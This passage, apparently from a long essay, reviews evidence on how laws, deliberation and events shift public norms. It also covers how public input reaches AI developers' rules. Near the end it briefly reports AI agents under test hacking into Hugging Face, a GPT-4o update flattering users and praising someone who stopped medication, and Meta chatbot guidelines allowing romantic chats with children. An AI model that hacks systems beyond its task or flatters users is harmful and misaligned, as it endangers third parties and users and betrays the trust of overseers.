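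According to the original paper, disciplinary reports of conflict fell by 30 percent over a year compared with the other schools. Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow (2018), in *Correction*, reduced this to 25 percent because they had calculated the original figure by dividing one rounded number by another. They noted that the overall effect was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the programme as a whole changed behaviour.

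The effect was stronger where the group included more social referents, and the referents spread the perception that conflict was less acceptable. Paluck and Shepherd found something similar in another school study, on harassment. EGAP's *Brief 05* reports that perceptions of the school's norms improved more among pupils with more ties to referents.

A popular pupil may act as a small focal point. When she objects to a cruel joke in the canteen, the others at the table learn what she thinks and know that everyone else there was watching too. But they may follow her just because they want to be like her, and the published results don't separate this motive from coordination.

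### The marriage ruling

Court rulings are harder to study because they usually take effect everywhere at once. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, avoided this problem by starting their study before the Supreme Court decided the case in June 2015. They recruited more than 1,600 people, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*. Some read that the Court would probably rule in favour of same-sex marriage, and others that it probably would not. Those who expected a favourable ruling perceived more public support for same-sex marriage and were more supportive themselves.

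Tankard and Paluck then surveyed a different group of 1,063 people five times, from March 2015 until four weeks after the real ruling. This time only perceived norms changed. People came to think that more Americans supported same-sex marriage, but their own attitudes stayed the same.

The attitude change in the experiment may have been a brief reaction to an article people had just read. The panel is better evidence about real rulings, though it had no control group. Its results match Gallup's polls, which found no obvious jump in support after the decision. Tankard suggests in an interview with the Association for Psychological Science that opinions are harder to shift than perceived norms because opinions are tied to people's other views, such as their religious beliefs.

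*The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?*, a Behavioral Scientist article by members of the research team, describes the same panel. It reports that perceived support rose among both liberals and conservatives, and by twice as much as personal support had risen in the previous 15 years. The second claim is hard to believe if it refers to percentage points. In Gallup's polls, personal support rose by 18 points between 2004 and 2015 alone, so perceived support would have had to rise by at least 36.

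Attitudes may follow the law over a longer period. Before the federal ruling, 35 states and Washington, DC, legalised same-sex marriage at different times over 11 years. Eugene Ofosu and colleagues compared trends in anti-gay bias before and after each state legalised it. They studied both explicit bias, which people admit to, and implicit bias, which psychologists usually infer from how quickly people pair words or pictures. Courthouse News reports that bias was already falling and fell about twice as fast after a state legalised same-sex marriage.

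This is a change in people's own attitudes, which is closer to a change in values than anything in the 2015 panel. But states may have legalised just as opinion was about to move faster anyway. Hehman, one of the researchers, accepts in a McGill University statement (2019) that the effect may go in both directions.

Iowa judges legalised same-sex marriage in 2009 against public opinion, so a surge of public support is unlikely to explain the decision. Kreitzer, Hamilton and Tolbert used a telephone survey of the same Iowans before and after the ruling. They found that some respondents changed their stated attitudes, and the researchers attribute this to pressure from the new norm. If they are right, some of these respondents may have changed only what they were willing to tell an interviewer.

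### When the public reacts against a ruling

In June 2022 the US Supreme Court went against majority public opinion by overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that had established a constitutional right to abortion. Clark, Paluck and colleagues, in *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, surveyed Americans before a draft of the decision leaked in May, after the leak, and after the official ruling.

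Perceived norms moved away from the ruling. Between the second and third surveys, people's estimates of other Americans' support for legal abortion rose by 2.4 percentage points among those interviewed both times and by 2.0 points in separate samples. People's own support for legal abortion did not change significantly among those interviewed both times, but it rose by 2.6 points in the separate samples.

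Clark and colleagues think that people were responding to the public reaction to the abortion ruling. Of 21 polls published around that time, 20 found strong support for abortion rights, and Twitter users posted about four million tweets on such polls immediately after the ruling. The ruling drew attention to the issue, but the outcry seems to have become the focal point. In 2015, the ruling and the public reaction had both favoured same-sex marriage. People heard about the Court's decision and also saw the White House lit up in rainbow colours, so the 2015 panel can't show which they responded to.

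The abortion ruling did have some direct influence on narrower questions. After the leak, Republicans in the repeat interviews became 5.7 points more likely to say that the Court should overturn *Roe*. After the official ruling, people's average estimate of when a fetus becomes viable fell from just above 15 weeks of pregnancy to just below it. The case concerned a Mississippi law that banned most abortions after 15 weeks, and that number apparently influenced people's estimates. If a regulator required AI agents to ask before any purchase over $50, people might similarly come to regard $50 as the natural limit.

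The clearest change was in views of the Court itself. Between April and June, its perceived legitimacy fell by 11.3 points among Democrats and rose by nearly 8 among Republicans. Other contested rulings in June may have contributed, but much of the change came right after the leak, before those rulings. An institution that only one party trusts may be less able to coordinate norms across the whole country in future.

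### Backlash

In the coordination model, a person with strong objections ignores a new norm but does not become more opposed to it. *Laws, Beliefs, and Backlash* (Wheaton, 2022) offers a reason why she might. People want their children, friends and neighbours to share their views. When a law threatens to change those people's views, its opponents express their own more strongly to compensate, while its supporters can do less to persuade others because the law already helps.

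Wheaton's main evidence comes from the Equal Rights Amendments, which wrote equality between men and women into state constitutions. The amendments were largely symbolic, and 15 states adopted them between 1970 and 1976, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Wheaton compared attitudes before and after adoption, including in neighbouring counties across state borders. Women became slightly more likely to believe in equality, but men became much less likely to. The reaction didn't fade, was stronger among men with children, and appeared in a weaker form in the next generation.

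He found no such reaction when women entered paid work or won elections. This supports Etzioni's view that a law works better if it follows a moral dialogue.

However, Wheaton also claims that virtually every major American social law of the past half-century caused a backlash, including the legalisation of same-sex marriage. By contrast, Bishin's *Granting gay rights does not lead to public opinion backlash* (2016) reports no evidence of a backlash against same-sex marriage, even among evangelicals. According to UCI News' *Political science study co-authored by UCI debunks idea of public opinion backlash*, his team surveyed more than 2,400 people in early June 2013, a few weeks before the Supreme Court issued two rulings in favour of gay rights.

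Ofosu and colleagues found that bias fell faster in states that legalised for themselves, but rose in the 15 states that had not done so before the federal ruling. Hehman suggests that support in those states may not yet have reached a tipping point. A national average could easily hide a rise confined to 15 states.

The first half of that result contradicts Wheaton. He reports that opinion moved against same-sex marriage after legalisation, whereas Ofosu and colleagues found that people became less biased. The studies measured different things, and someone could feel warmer towards gay people while still objecting to the law, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. Someone would need to apply both methods to the same survey questions to settle it. The review *Perceived psychosocial impacts of legalized same-sex marriage* concludes that studies generally link legalisation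 with greater support for gay rights.

An apparent public backlash may also be the work of a few organised opponents. Bishin, Hayes and colleagues argue in *Elite-Led Mobilization and Gay Rights* that anti-gay leaders, mainly white evangelicals, mobilised opposition to gain political power. This could explain why 35 states had passed laws against same-sex marriage by 2001 while public support for it was growing. The explanation fits the Equal Rights Amendments less well, because Wheaton looked for signs that opponents' campaigns or the media had caused the men's reaction and found none.

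Leaders can also give their followers a rival focal point. Suppose a country has two camps of equal size, whose members care only about fitting in with their own side. Let $a = 3$ and $b = 2$, and suppose members of both camps at first expect 25 percent of their own side to follow a new norm. When a court endorses the norm, one camp's leaders celebrate the ruling, and their followers now expect 45 percent of their side to comply. The other camp's leaders condemn it, and their followers' expectation falls to 15 percent.

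Only the first camp switches, although nobody's values have changed. The national average has risen only from 25 to 30 percent, so a researcher who applied the 40 percent threshold to the whole country would wrongly predict that nobody would switch. An accident involving an AI agent could divide people in the same way if one side's commentators blamed the company and the other side's blamed the user.

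### When new behaviour becomes a new value

A norm that rests only on expectations can collapse as quickly as it formed. In the model with $a = 3$ and $b = 2$, everyone would return to the old norm if a later event pushed expectations below 40 percent. If people had come to believe in the new norm by then, so that $c$ had risen from 0 to 1, the new norm would survive unless expectations fell below 20 percent.

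The Association for Psychological Science notes earlier research in which perceived norms changed personal attitudes over time. This could happen through experience, as when a Saudi husband who hesitated to let his wife work finds that the neighbours don't gossip and the family has more money, and starts to think that women ought to have the choice. It could also happen through upbringing. The Mexican villagers who said they would teach their children to share the housework might raise people who think sharing it is normal. But Wheaton's results suggest that parents can also pass on resistance to a new norm.

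The evidence on same-sex marriage may look inconsistent because the studies covered different lengths of time. Tankard and Paluck's study ended four weeks after the ruling, when people had barely had a chance to live with it, while Ofosu and colleagues compared trends over years. But none of the experiments and surveys described here followed the same people long enough to test whether their behaviour changed before their values did.

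Penalties might slow this process. A company that adds an approval step to avoid a fine can attribute its decision to the fine, and its managers have less reason to ask whether users deserve the choice. Etzioni draws a similar distinction between people who obey because they are forced to and people who are convinced. But a penalty may also keep the approval step in place long enough that users get used to it and would miss it if it were removed.

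A year after a ruling led every company to add the step, researchers could test whether users had come to value it. They could let a random sample of users switch it off in private, and truthfully tell half of them how many others had already done so. Users who kept the step regardless of what they heard about others would probably value it for itself. If many switched it off only after learning that others had, the norm would still depend on what users expected of each other.

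## What has moved public values about technology: nuclear power, modified crops, IVF and AI

Governments have used organised deliberation to settle disputes about earlier technologies, while accidents and inventions have started much wider, unorganised arguments. These cases cover longer periods than most of the experiments on court rulings and doorstep conversations. Their weakness is that pollsters rarely asked the right question beforehand, because they didn't know it would matter.

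### Britain debates modified crops

In 2003, while the British government was considering whether to let farmers grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially, it sponsored a national debate called GM Nation? and promised to take the findings into account. Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, who evaluated the debate, describe it as an experiment in public participation on a scale new to Britain. According to Gaskell's *Science policy and society* (2004), the official aim was to give the government useful information about the public's views, "particularly at the grass roots level". Like Fishkin's deliberative polls, the debate was meant to inform a decision, not to change anyone's values.

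Anyone could come to the open meetings and fill in a feedback form, on paper or online. The organisers received 36,557 forms, or about one for every 1,600 people in the country. *Most Britons oppose GM crops*, published by GMWatch, a website that campaigns against the crops, reports that 54 percent of the forms opposed ever growing GM crops in Britain. Only 2 percent accepted them in any circumstances, and 86 percent of respondents were not happy to eat GM food.

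People who attend an open meeting on GM crops probably already have a view on them. The organisers therefore also recruited ten small groups, excluding anyone who knew a lot about the controversy or had taken part in it. Each group met at the start of the debate and again at the end. According to the Open University, the organisers saw these groups as a kind of control that would show how far the people at the open meetings represented everyone else.

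The groups could help answer that question, but they couldn't show the effect of deliberation, because their members discussed GM crops too. The organisers concluded that people's attitudes hardened as they engaged more with the subject. But without a true control group, they couldn't separate the effect of the discussions from that of the many newspaper stories about GM food at the time.

As a better check on the feedback forms, the evaluators commissioned the polling company MORI to survey the public between 19 July and 12 September 2003, just after the debate ended. FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) reports that 36 percent opposed GM food, 13 percent supported it, and about two in five did neither. The forms had exaggerated the strength of opposition, though part of the difference comes from the wording, since someone with no firm view on GM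 food may still prefer not to eat it.

MORI's survey can't show how much the debate influenced people without strong views, because MORI did not question the same people, or a similar sample, beforehand. FoodNavigator nevertheless takes the large undecided group as proof that the debate made little impression on them. The survey also found that 85 percent thought scientists knew too little about the long-term health effects for anyone to make a decision yet, so many of the undecided may have had clear values and been waiting for the facts.

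### South Korea's unfinished reactors

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in 2017 and planned to move the country away from nuclear power. He had said he would cancel two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, but builders had already completed nearly 30 percent of the work, at a cost of about $1.4 billion. Moon suspended construction and had a committee hold a deliberative poll on whether to finish the reactors.

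The committee first phoned about 20,000 people. It then chose 500 at random, taking account of the country's demographics, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017). Participedia, an online collection of case studies on public participation, reports that 478 of them attended an orientation day in September and that 471 voted at the end. Participants received a 70-page book. The committee wrote the chapters on the process and the science of nuclear power, and leading organisations on each side wrote the chapters for and against the reactors, which kept the committee from softening either side's case. In October, participants spent three days together.

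The result was 59.5 percent for finishing the reactors and 40.5 percent for abandoning them. *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project* (Jung, 2017) quotes the committee's chairman, Kim Ji-hyung, as saying that participants had become "increasingly convinced" and that many people in their 20s and 30s had changed their views. The committee cited a stable electricity supply as a main reason, according to VnExpress's *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors*.

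The two percentages add up to 100, so the final result includes no undecided participants. Some of the increase in support may therefore have come from participants who had no opinion at first, as happened with some questions in Meta's chatbot forum in Germany. The committee also had no control group.

A different question in the final survey says more about values. Power Magazine reports that 53.2 percent of participants wanted South Korea to rely less on nuclear power, 35.5 percent wanted no change and 9.7 percent wanted more. The share who wanted to finish the reactors and the share who wanted less nuclear power add up to more than 100 percent:

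$$59.5 + 53.2 - 100 = 12.7.$$

At least 12.7 percent of participants, or about 60 people, must therefore have held both positions. They may have thought it wasteful to abandon reactors the country had partly paid for, but hoped it would build no more. Anyone who saw only the Shin-Kori vote might have concluded that deliberation had turned people in favour of nuclear power.

Moon accepted the result. Nuclear Engineering International reports that he promised to resume construction quickly and to make reactors safer. This mini-public reversed a president's own pledge, and few others have had such a direct effect. But Moon had agreed to ask only about two reactors, and the participants' wish for less nuclear power supported his wider policy.

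It is much less clear whether national opinion followed. VnExpress quotes Kim as saying that 59.5 percent of responding South Koreans chose to resume construction, but that is a share of the 471 people who had spent a month preparing, not of the public as a whole. The public was still divided over Moon's plan to give up nuclear power when the committee reported, according to Aju Business Daily. To see whether national opinion had changed, the committee could have phoned a new random sample a few months after the decision, asked the same question and compared the answers with those from its first round of phone interviews. Its later surveys covered only the participants.

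### Reactor accidents and the first IVF birth

Public arguments about nuclear power followed the accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 and Fukushima in Japan in 2011, without any committee organising them. Etzioni gives Three Mile Island as an example of an event that can start a moral dialogue. However, American opposition to new reactors had been growing before the accident, and electricity companies had almost stopped ordering them because costs were rising and demand was growing more slowly than expected. Comparing opinion in 1978 and 1980 would therefore overstate the accident's effect, because some of the change was already under way. A fairer test would be to extend the earlier trend past 1979 and measure how far opinion departed from it.

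The Fukushima accident had its most dramatic political effect in Germany, where Angela Merkel's government decided within months to close every reactor by 2022. But Germany had already passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002, and Merkel's government had postponed the closures in 2010, just a year before the accident. Many Germans had opposed nuclear power for decades. The accident may have mattered mainly because politicians could no longer expect voters to tolerate the delay.

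People in many other countries also became warier of nuclear power after Fukushima. They may have kept the same values and only come to think nuclear power was more dangerous. If so, their old opinions could return after several years without another accident.

In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, had the opposite history. In July 1978, Lesley Brown gave birth in England to the first IVF baby. Some critics feared that such children would be unhealthy, while others thought it wrong to create embryos that might never be implanted. Millions of IVF births have since dispelled the fear about health, and IVF has become routine medicine in many countries. Some still hold the moral objection, most prominently the Catholic Church.

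A survey that measured only approval of IVF would combine these two objections. Approval could rise a lot even if nobody had changed their view of the moral status of an embryo.

Direct experience is also a strong alternative to moral dialogue as an explanation for why people accepted IVF, just as contact with gay people is for same-sex marriage. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare people who know an IVF family with people who don't, and to ask about unused embryos separately.

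### American concern about AI since 2021

Opinion on AI is easier to follow because several organisations have asked the same questions repeatedly. Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*).

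| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Almost all of the national increase came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the national figure has barely moved since. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT late in 2022, and people could suddenly try AI at home and read about it every day.

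The average held steady because two large changes cancelled each other out. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Some people changed age group during that time, as someone aged 28 in 2023 had left the youngest group by 2026, but three years of ageing can't explain changes this large.

The comparison with 2021 is imperfect because, as Roser notes in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), Pew's question that year included a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs". But a different series also shows people becoming more negative. Research!America's *As AI becomes mainstream, public opinion shifts* (2026) reports on a poll that asks people to choose between two statements. From 2020 to 2026, the share who chose the one about AI's potential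 to improve life fell from about 52 to 43 percent, while the share who chose the one about risks, such as job losses and misuse of data, rose from about 33 to 49 percent.

A third series, reported in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), looks quite different. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40 percent in 2023, 31 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in May 2026. The public appears to have turned sharply against AI only if the comparison starts in 2025, because the 2026 figure is almost the same as the one for 2023.

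Gallup's figures for young adults agree with Pew's. Among people under 30, the share who saw more harm than good rose from 30 percent in 2023 to 36 percent in 2025 and 47 percent in 2026. If people under 30 make up about a fifth of adults, the share among older adults must therefore have fallen from about 42 percent in 2023 to 30 percent in 2025, then risen to 37 percent in 2026. An attitude that shifts this much and then reverses by more than half within a year doesn't look like a settled value.

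Many of the people who have become more negative about AI seem to be worried about work. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in 2026. Gallup found a similar rise, from 62 to 75 percent in one year. These are predictions about the economy, and a young graduate can become more pessimistic about her prospects without changing her mind about how AI should behave. Fear about jobs and wider concern about AI have risen together in this age group, but the surveys don't show that the first caused the second.

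### More use and more worry

Experience with IVF probably made people more comfortable with it. Americans have also become much more familiar with AI, but that has not made them more comfortable with it. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) finds that the share who used AI every day in their personal lives rose from 14 to 21 percent between April and November 2025, and the share who never used it fell from 51 to 38 percent.

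Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37 to 51 percent between April 2025 and March 2026. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives also rose, from 44 to 55 percent. Part of this second increase probably came from people who had just formed an opinion, because the share who didn't know or gave no answer fell from 18 to 11 percent. The share who expected more good than harm fell by only 4 points.

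National averages like these can't show whether using AI makes a person more worried, because new users might be delighted with it while people who have never tried it become more hostile. Only a study that followed the same people over time could tell. It would also have to account for people who use AI because an employer or a teacher requires it, and who may resent it for that reason.

Some evidence suggests that people who use AI share the worry. McClain and Park report that most adults under 30 use chatbots, and that these young adults are as likely to say chatbots hurt their creativity as help it. People also distinguish between their own experience and AI's wider effects. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) describes an October 2026 poll in which 57 percent said AI was bad for society, while 50 percent said it was good for them personally.

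Someone who finds a chatbot useful but thinks it harms society is judging more than their own convenience, and Etzioni expects people to discuss such judgements in moral dialogue. But the person may simply be repeating what they have read about other people's jobs.

### Before and after the Hugging Face attack

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. In September a researcher at Anthropic resigned, warning that AI might wipe out humanity. Days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to control the speed of AI development. The heads of rival companies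 publicly supported him.

Most of the long-running surveys had finished before the attack and the appeals, so these events were not what made Americans more negative about AI in those surveys. Pew Research Center (2026) interviewed people from 22 to 28 June, Gallup in May and Quinnipiac in March. The events still look like ideal focal points, since millions of people heard about them at about the same time.

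The best available series that continued through the summer is a Reuters/Ipsos question about whether AI has a negative impact on society. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39 percent said so in a poll that ended on 20 September, compared with 36 percent in August. It was the highest figure since the question began in March. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll was the same size, and both were simple random samples, a change would have to exceed

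$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.36 \times 0.64 + 0.39 \times 0.61}{1277}} \approx 0.038,$$

or about 3.8 points, to be statistically significant. The actual rise was 3 points, so chance could explain it. The August poll also took place after the attack had become public, which means that the comparison tests the effect of September's news and not of the attack itself.

In the September poll, 69 percent of respondents said they had followed reports that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Slowing down would be good according to 55 percent, while 13 percent thought it would be bad. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes similar opinions in a poll taken the same week. Very few people wanted to stop AI development completely, partly because most thought the United States needed AI to compete with other countries.

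However, 71 percent of Americans already thought AI was developing too quickly in a poll of 9 to 11 May (YouGov, 2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives a figure of 64 percent from a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, which Labow also presents in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The apparent fall may not be real, because YouGov's panels consist of volunteers, whereas NORC recruits its panel at random. Roser leaves polls of volunteers out of his comparison. In one such poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but Pew found only 3 percent when it asked its randomly recruited panel the same question. Still, the two results on AI don't support the idea that the summer's events created a demand for slower development.

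The events may have done more to divide the parties. In YouGov's May poll, 77 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans said AI was moving too fast, and YouGov found a smaller gap at the end of that month. In the September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about half of Republicans did. By then President Trump had publicly opposed slowing down and called warnings about AI a "hoax", and Republicans may have followed him.

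Other surveys give this explanation mixed support. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18 to 21 September, reports that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious. In Pew's June survey, the parties were only 7 points apart on whether they were more concerned than excited. But the two polls asked different questions, and the same pollster would have to repeat the same question to show that the gap had widened. CBS News also found in September that views on AI did not closely follow party.

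Reported fear of the most extreme outcomes is especially sensitive to wording. Roser cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk. In the October poll that ABC News describes, 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction. Both figures may be right, because a person can be somewhat concerned about an outcome they think very unlikely. In the same October poll, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems. The attack on Hugging Face may have contributed to that result, but showing this would require an earlier figure for comparison.

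### The cases side by side

The table sets out what the evidence can show for each case. "Public argument" covers conversations, media coverage and events that nobody organised as a deliberation.

| Case | Process | Change | How long it lasted | Comparison | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM Nation?, 2003 | Open debate and recruited groups | Unknown for the public | Unknown | National survey afterwards only | People with strong views chose to attend |
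| Shin-Kori, 2017 | Deliberative poll | Growing support for finishing the reactors, to 59.5% | Unknown | Participants' earlier answers | Undecided people made up their minds |
| Reactor accidents, 1979 and 2011 | Public argument | Less support for nuclear power | Varied by country | Trend before each accident | A higher estimate of the danger |
| IVF since 1978 | Public argument | Much wider acceptance | Decades | People who know no IVF family | Direct experience |
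| Concern about AI, 2021–2023 | Public argument | +15 points | Still present in June 2026 | None | First use of chatbots |
| Concern about AI among under-30s, 2023–2026 | Public argument | +13 points | Still rising in June 2026 | Ages 50–64 (−12 points) | Fear of losing jobs |
| Negative views of AI, August–September 2026 | Public appeals and news | +3 points | Too early to tell | None | Chance |

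The table does not show that public argument changes values more than deliberation does. The increases in concern about AI are national averages over several years, while the Korean poll followed 471 people for about a month. The organisers of both deliberations also stopped asking questions once the government had its advice, so they could have missed a lasting effect. Pew, which had no decision to inform, has kept asking.

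### What people want AI to do

None of the long-running survey series on AI includes a question about how an AI system should behave. Pew asks about feelings and Gallup asks about harm, but neither asks what a chatbot should tell its users or whether an agent should get permission before it pays for something. Answers to either survey's question could change because people learn new facts, even if their values stay the same. For example, a woman who never wanted anyone to spend her money without permission may become more concerned when she reads about agents that can shop on their own.

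Questions that make people choose between two goods come closer to measuring values. Pollsters asked one such question before the summer of 2026 and another after it. In a Fox News survey from December 2025, 8 in 10 voters favoured a careful approach to developing AI, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries such as China (Balara, 2025). In the September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent said developing AI safely and responsibly was more important, and 23 percent said staying ahead of the rest of the world was.

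The polls worded their questions differently, and Fox interviewed registered voters while Reuters/Ipsos interviewed all adults, so the slightly lower figure in September doesn't mean people had become less cautious. But the preference for caution was already very strong before the attack and the appeals. If those events changed anything, it was more likely people's sense of urgency than what they ranked first.

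The closest thing to a widely shared norm in these surveys is that people should stay in charge of AI. In the poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about 8 in 10 adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, said it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure that AI stays under human control. Participants in the deliberative forums and the Collective Intelligence Project's survey similarly preferred agents that ask before acting. Nobody had put the same question to a comparable sample five years earlier, so we can't tell whether the norm is new or people have agreed with it for decades.

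A growing demand for control might also reflect falling trust. The Collective Intelligence Project surveys people in many countries about AI through its Global Dialogues. Its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* reports that how much oversight people want often depends on whether their society trusts institutions or technology more. In the United States, Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30 to 20 percent between 2025 and 2026. A young adult who stops trusting a company may want an approval step that seemed pointless a year earlier, even if their values haven't changed.

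Researchers could separate trust from values by asking everyone whether a shopping agent that had made no mistakes in a year should still need permission. People who said no would probably want control over real agents because they expect errors. People who said yes would be more likely to think that the decision belongs to them, however well the software chooses. If pollsters repeated the question for several years, a rise in the share who said yes would be much better evidence of a change in values than any of the increases in concern since 2021.

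## How public judgements reach an AI system's behaviour

Public judgements about AI change an AI system only if someone who controls a model, a product or a law acts on them. For chatbots, this is usually the developer, who can follow the advice of a citizens' forum, give in to a protest or ignore both.

### OpenAI asks about its Model Spec

In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people how its models should behave, compared their answers with its Model Spec, and used the differences to revise the document. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the process in unusual detail.

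The participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States, and all could read English. They didn't read the Model Spec. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each one and explained the ranking. OpenAI had chosen the prompts and generated the answers.

To find out where people disagreed with the Spec, OpenAI had a language model rank the same answers by how well they followed the Spec. Participants agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time. If that figure counts pairs of answers, a random ranking would have agreed with participants 50 percent of the time. But OpenAI had earlier trained the ranking model on human preference data, so the model may have agreed with participants because it had learned what people like, even where the Spec required something else.

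Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI tried two ways of turning them into proposals. In one, a language model looked for patterns of disagreement, suggested new wording and kept whatever brought the rankings closer to participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher read the responses and suggested changes, and a model checked them against participants' written reasons. The researcher realised that people would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the automated method missed.

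OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided what to do with the proposals. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the project, lists three of the outcomes:

- OpenAI adopted a clarification that its models may write persuasive political content for a broad audience, whichever politician or party it concerns.
- It refused to allow more political content tailored to particular people, which many participants had favoured, because of the risk of targeting voters individually on a large scale.
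- It deferred a proposal to allow erotica for consenting adults. A large share of participants supported this, and OpenAI had already intended to allow it, but said that it needed better safeguards first.

The change OpenAI adopted was small, since the old wording already allowed general persuasive content. OpenAI also says it is less likely to accept changes to rules near the top of the Spec's hierarchy, which users cannot override. The public therefore had most influence over default behaviour, some of which users could have changed for themselves.

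The refusal is defensible because participants judged one answer at a time. A letter urging one retired nurse to vote for a candidate seems harmless, but a campaign could order a million such letters, each written for a different person. In a deliberative forum, organisers could have explained this risk to participants and asked them again, but OpenAI did not check its final proposals with them. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* still prohibit individualised campaign messages, even if a person reviews them before they go out.

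The process was also slow. OpenAI mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people in February 2025. It announced the results in August and said the changes would come in the next version of the Spec. If the pilot studies were part of the same project, people waited at least six months for their answers to affect the rules. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes this kind of consultation as something OpenAI is still investing in.

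### Who wrote Claude's constitution

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) calls the document a crucial part of training. The company had helped write a constitution based on public input in 2023, but the acknowledgements in *Claude's Constitution* don't mention a public panel.

Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, is named as the primary author. Joe Carlsmith, also of Anthropic, wrote significant parts. More than 30 other employees, including three co-authors of the 2023 experiment, gave feedback. Several Claude models commented on drafts and drafted some passages. Seventeen people outside the company gave detailed comments, including the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, the philosopher Will MacAskill and two Catholic clergymen.

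These outsiders could examine a very long document closely, which a random sample of the public would struggle to do in a weekend. But Anthropic didn't choose them to resemble the people who use Claude, and the outsiders couldn't make the company accept their advice.

The constitution gives its highest priority to Claude not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI. The September 2026 polls show that most Americans also want people to stay in control of AI. This agreement doesn't show that the public influenced the text. Anthropic had its own reasons for the rule, mainly that training is still unreliable and could leave a model with harmful values.

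The public saw the document before Anthropic released it. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, recounts that in late 2025 Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a text about its values. Askell confirmed that Anthropic had used the text in training, and the company released the official version within about two months. The leak may have sped up publication, though Anthropic might have published the document anyway.

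Anthropic says it will keep revising the constitution. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wants the company to promise to always consult Askell and the latest Claude Opus model about changes, and to announce publicly if it overrules either. This would make revisions easier to follow, but the public still wouldn't have a say in them.

### After the Meta and Stanford forums

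Meta says the November 2025 forum on AI agents could serve as a "blueprint" for further discussion between companies. In its account of the results, Meta does not mention changing any product or promising to do so.

A product that matches a forum's earlier findings doesn't prove that the forum influenced the company. For example, participants in the 2023 chatbot forum liked chatbots remembering past conversations if users can see and delete the history. In early 2025 Meta gave its chatbot a memory that users could edit. But OpenAI had added a similar feature to ChatGPT a year earlier, so Meta may only have been keeping up with a competitor. To show that a forum made a difference, a company would have to publish its plans from before the forum.

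One forum's results also appear not to have reached Meta's rules. Most participants in the 2023 forum wanted chatbots to keep to friendly companionship. In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. The forum's proposals had not singled out children, but anyone at Meta using the results to write chatbot rules should have noticed the conflict.

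### Two protests over one model

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter people. Users posted examples of it praising terrible ideas, and one widely shared conversation showed it congratulating someone who claimed to have stopped taking medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

The Model Spec had included a rule against flattery, or "sycophancy", since February, so the protest made OpenAI enforce an existing norm rather than adopt a new one. *SpecEval* (2025) examines how well models conform to their developers' published specifications. This matters to anyone organising a public consultation because, as the flattering update shows, a forum could persuade a developer to change its rules without changing what its chatbot does.

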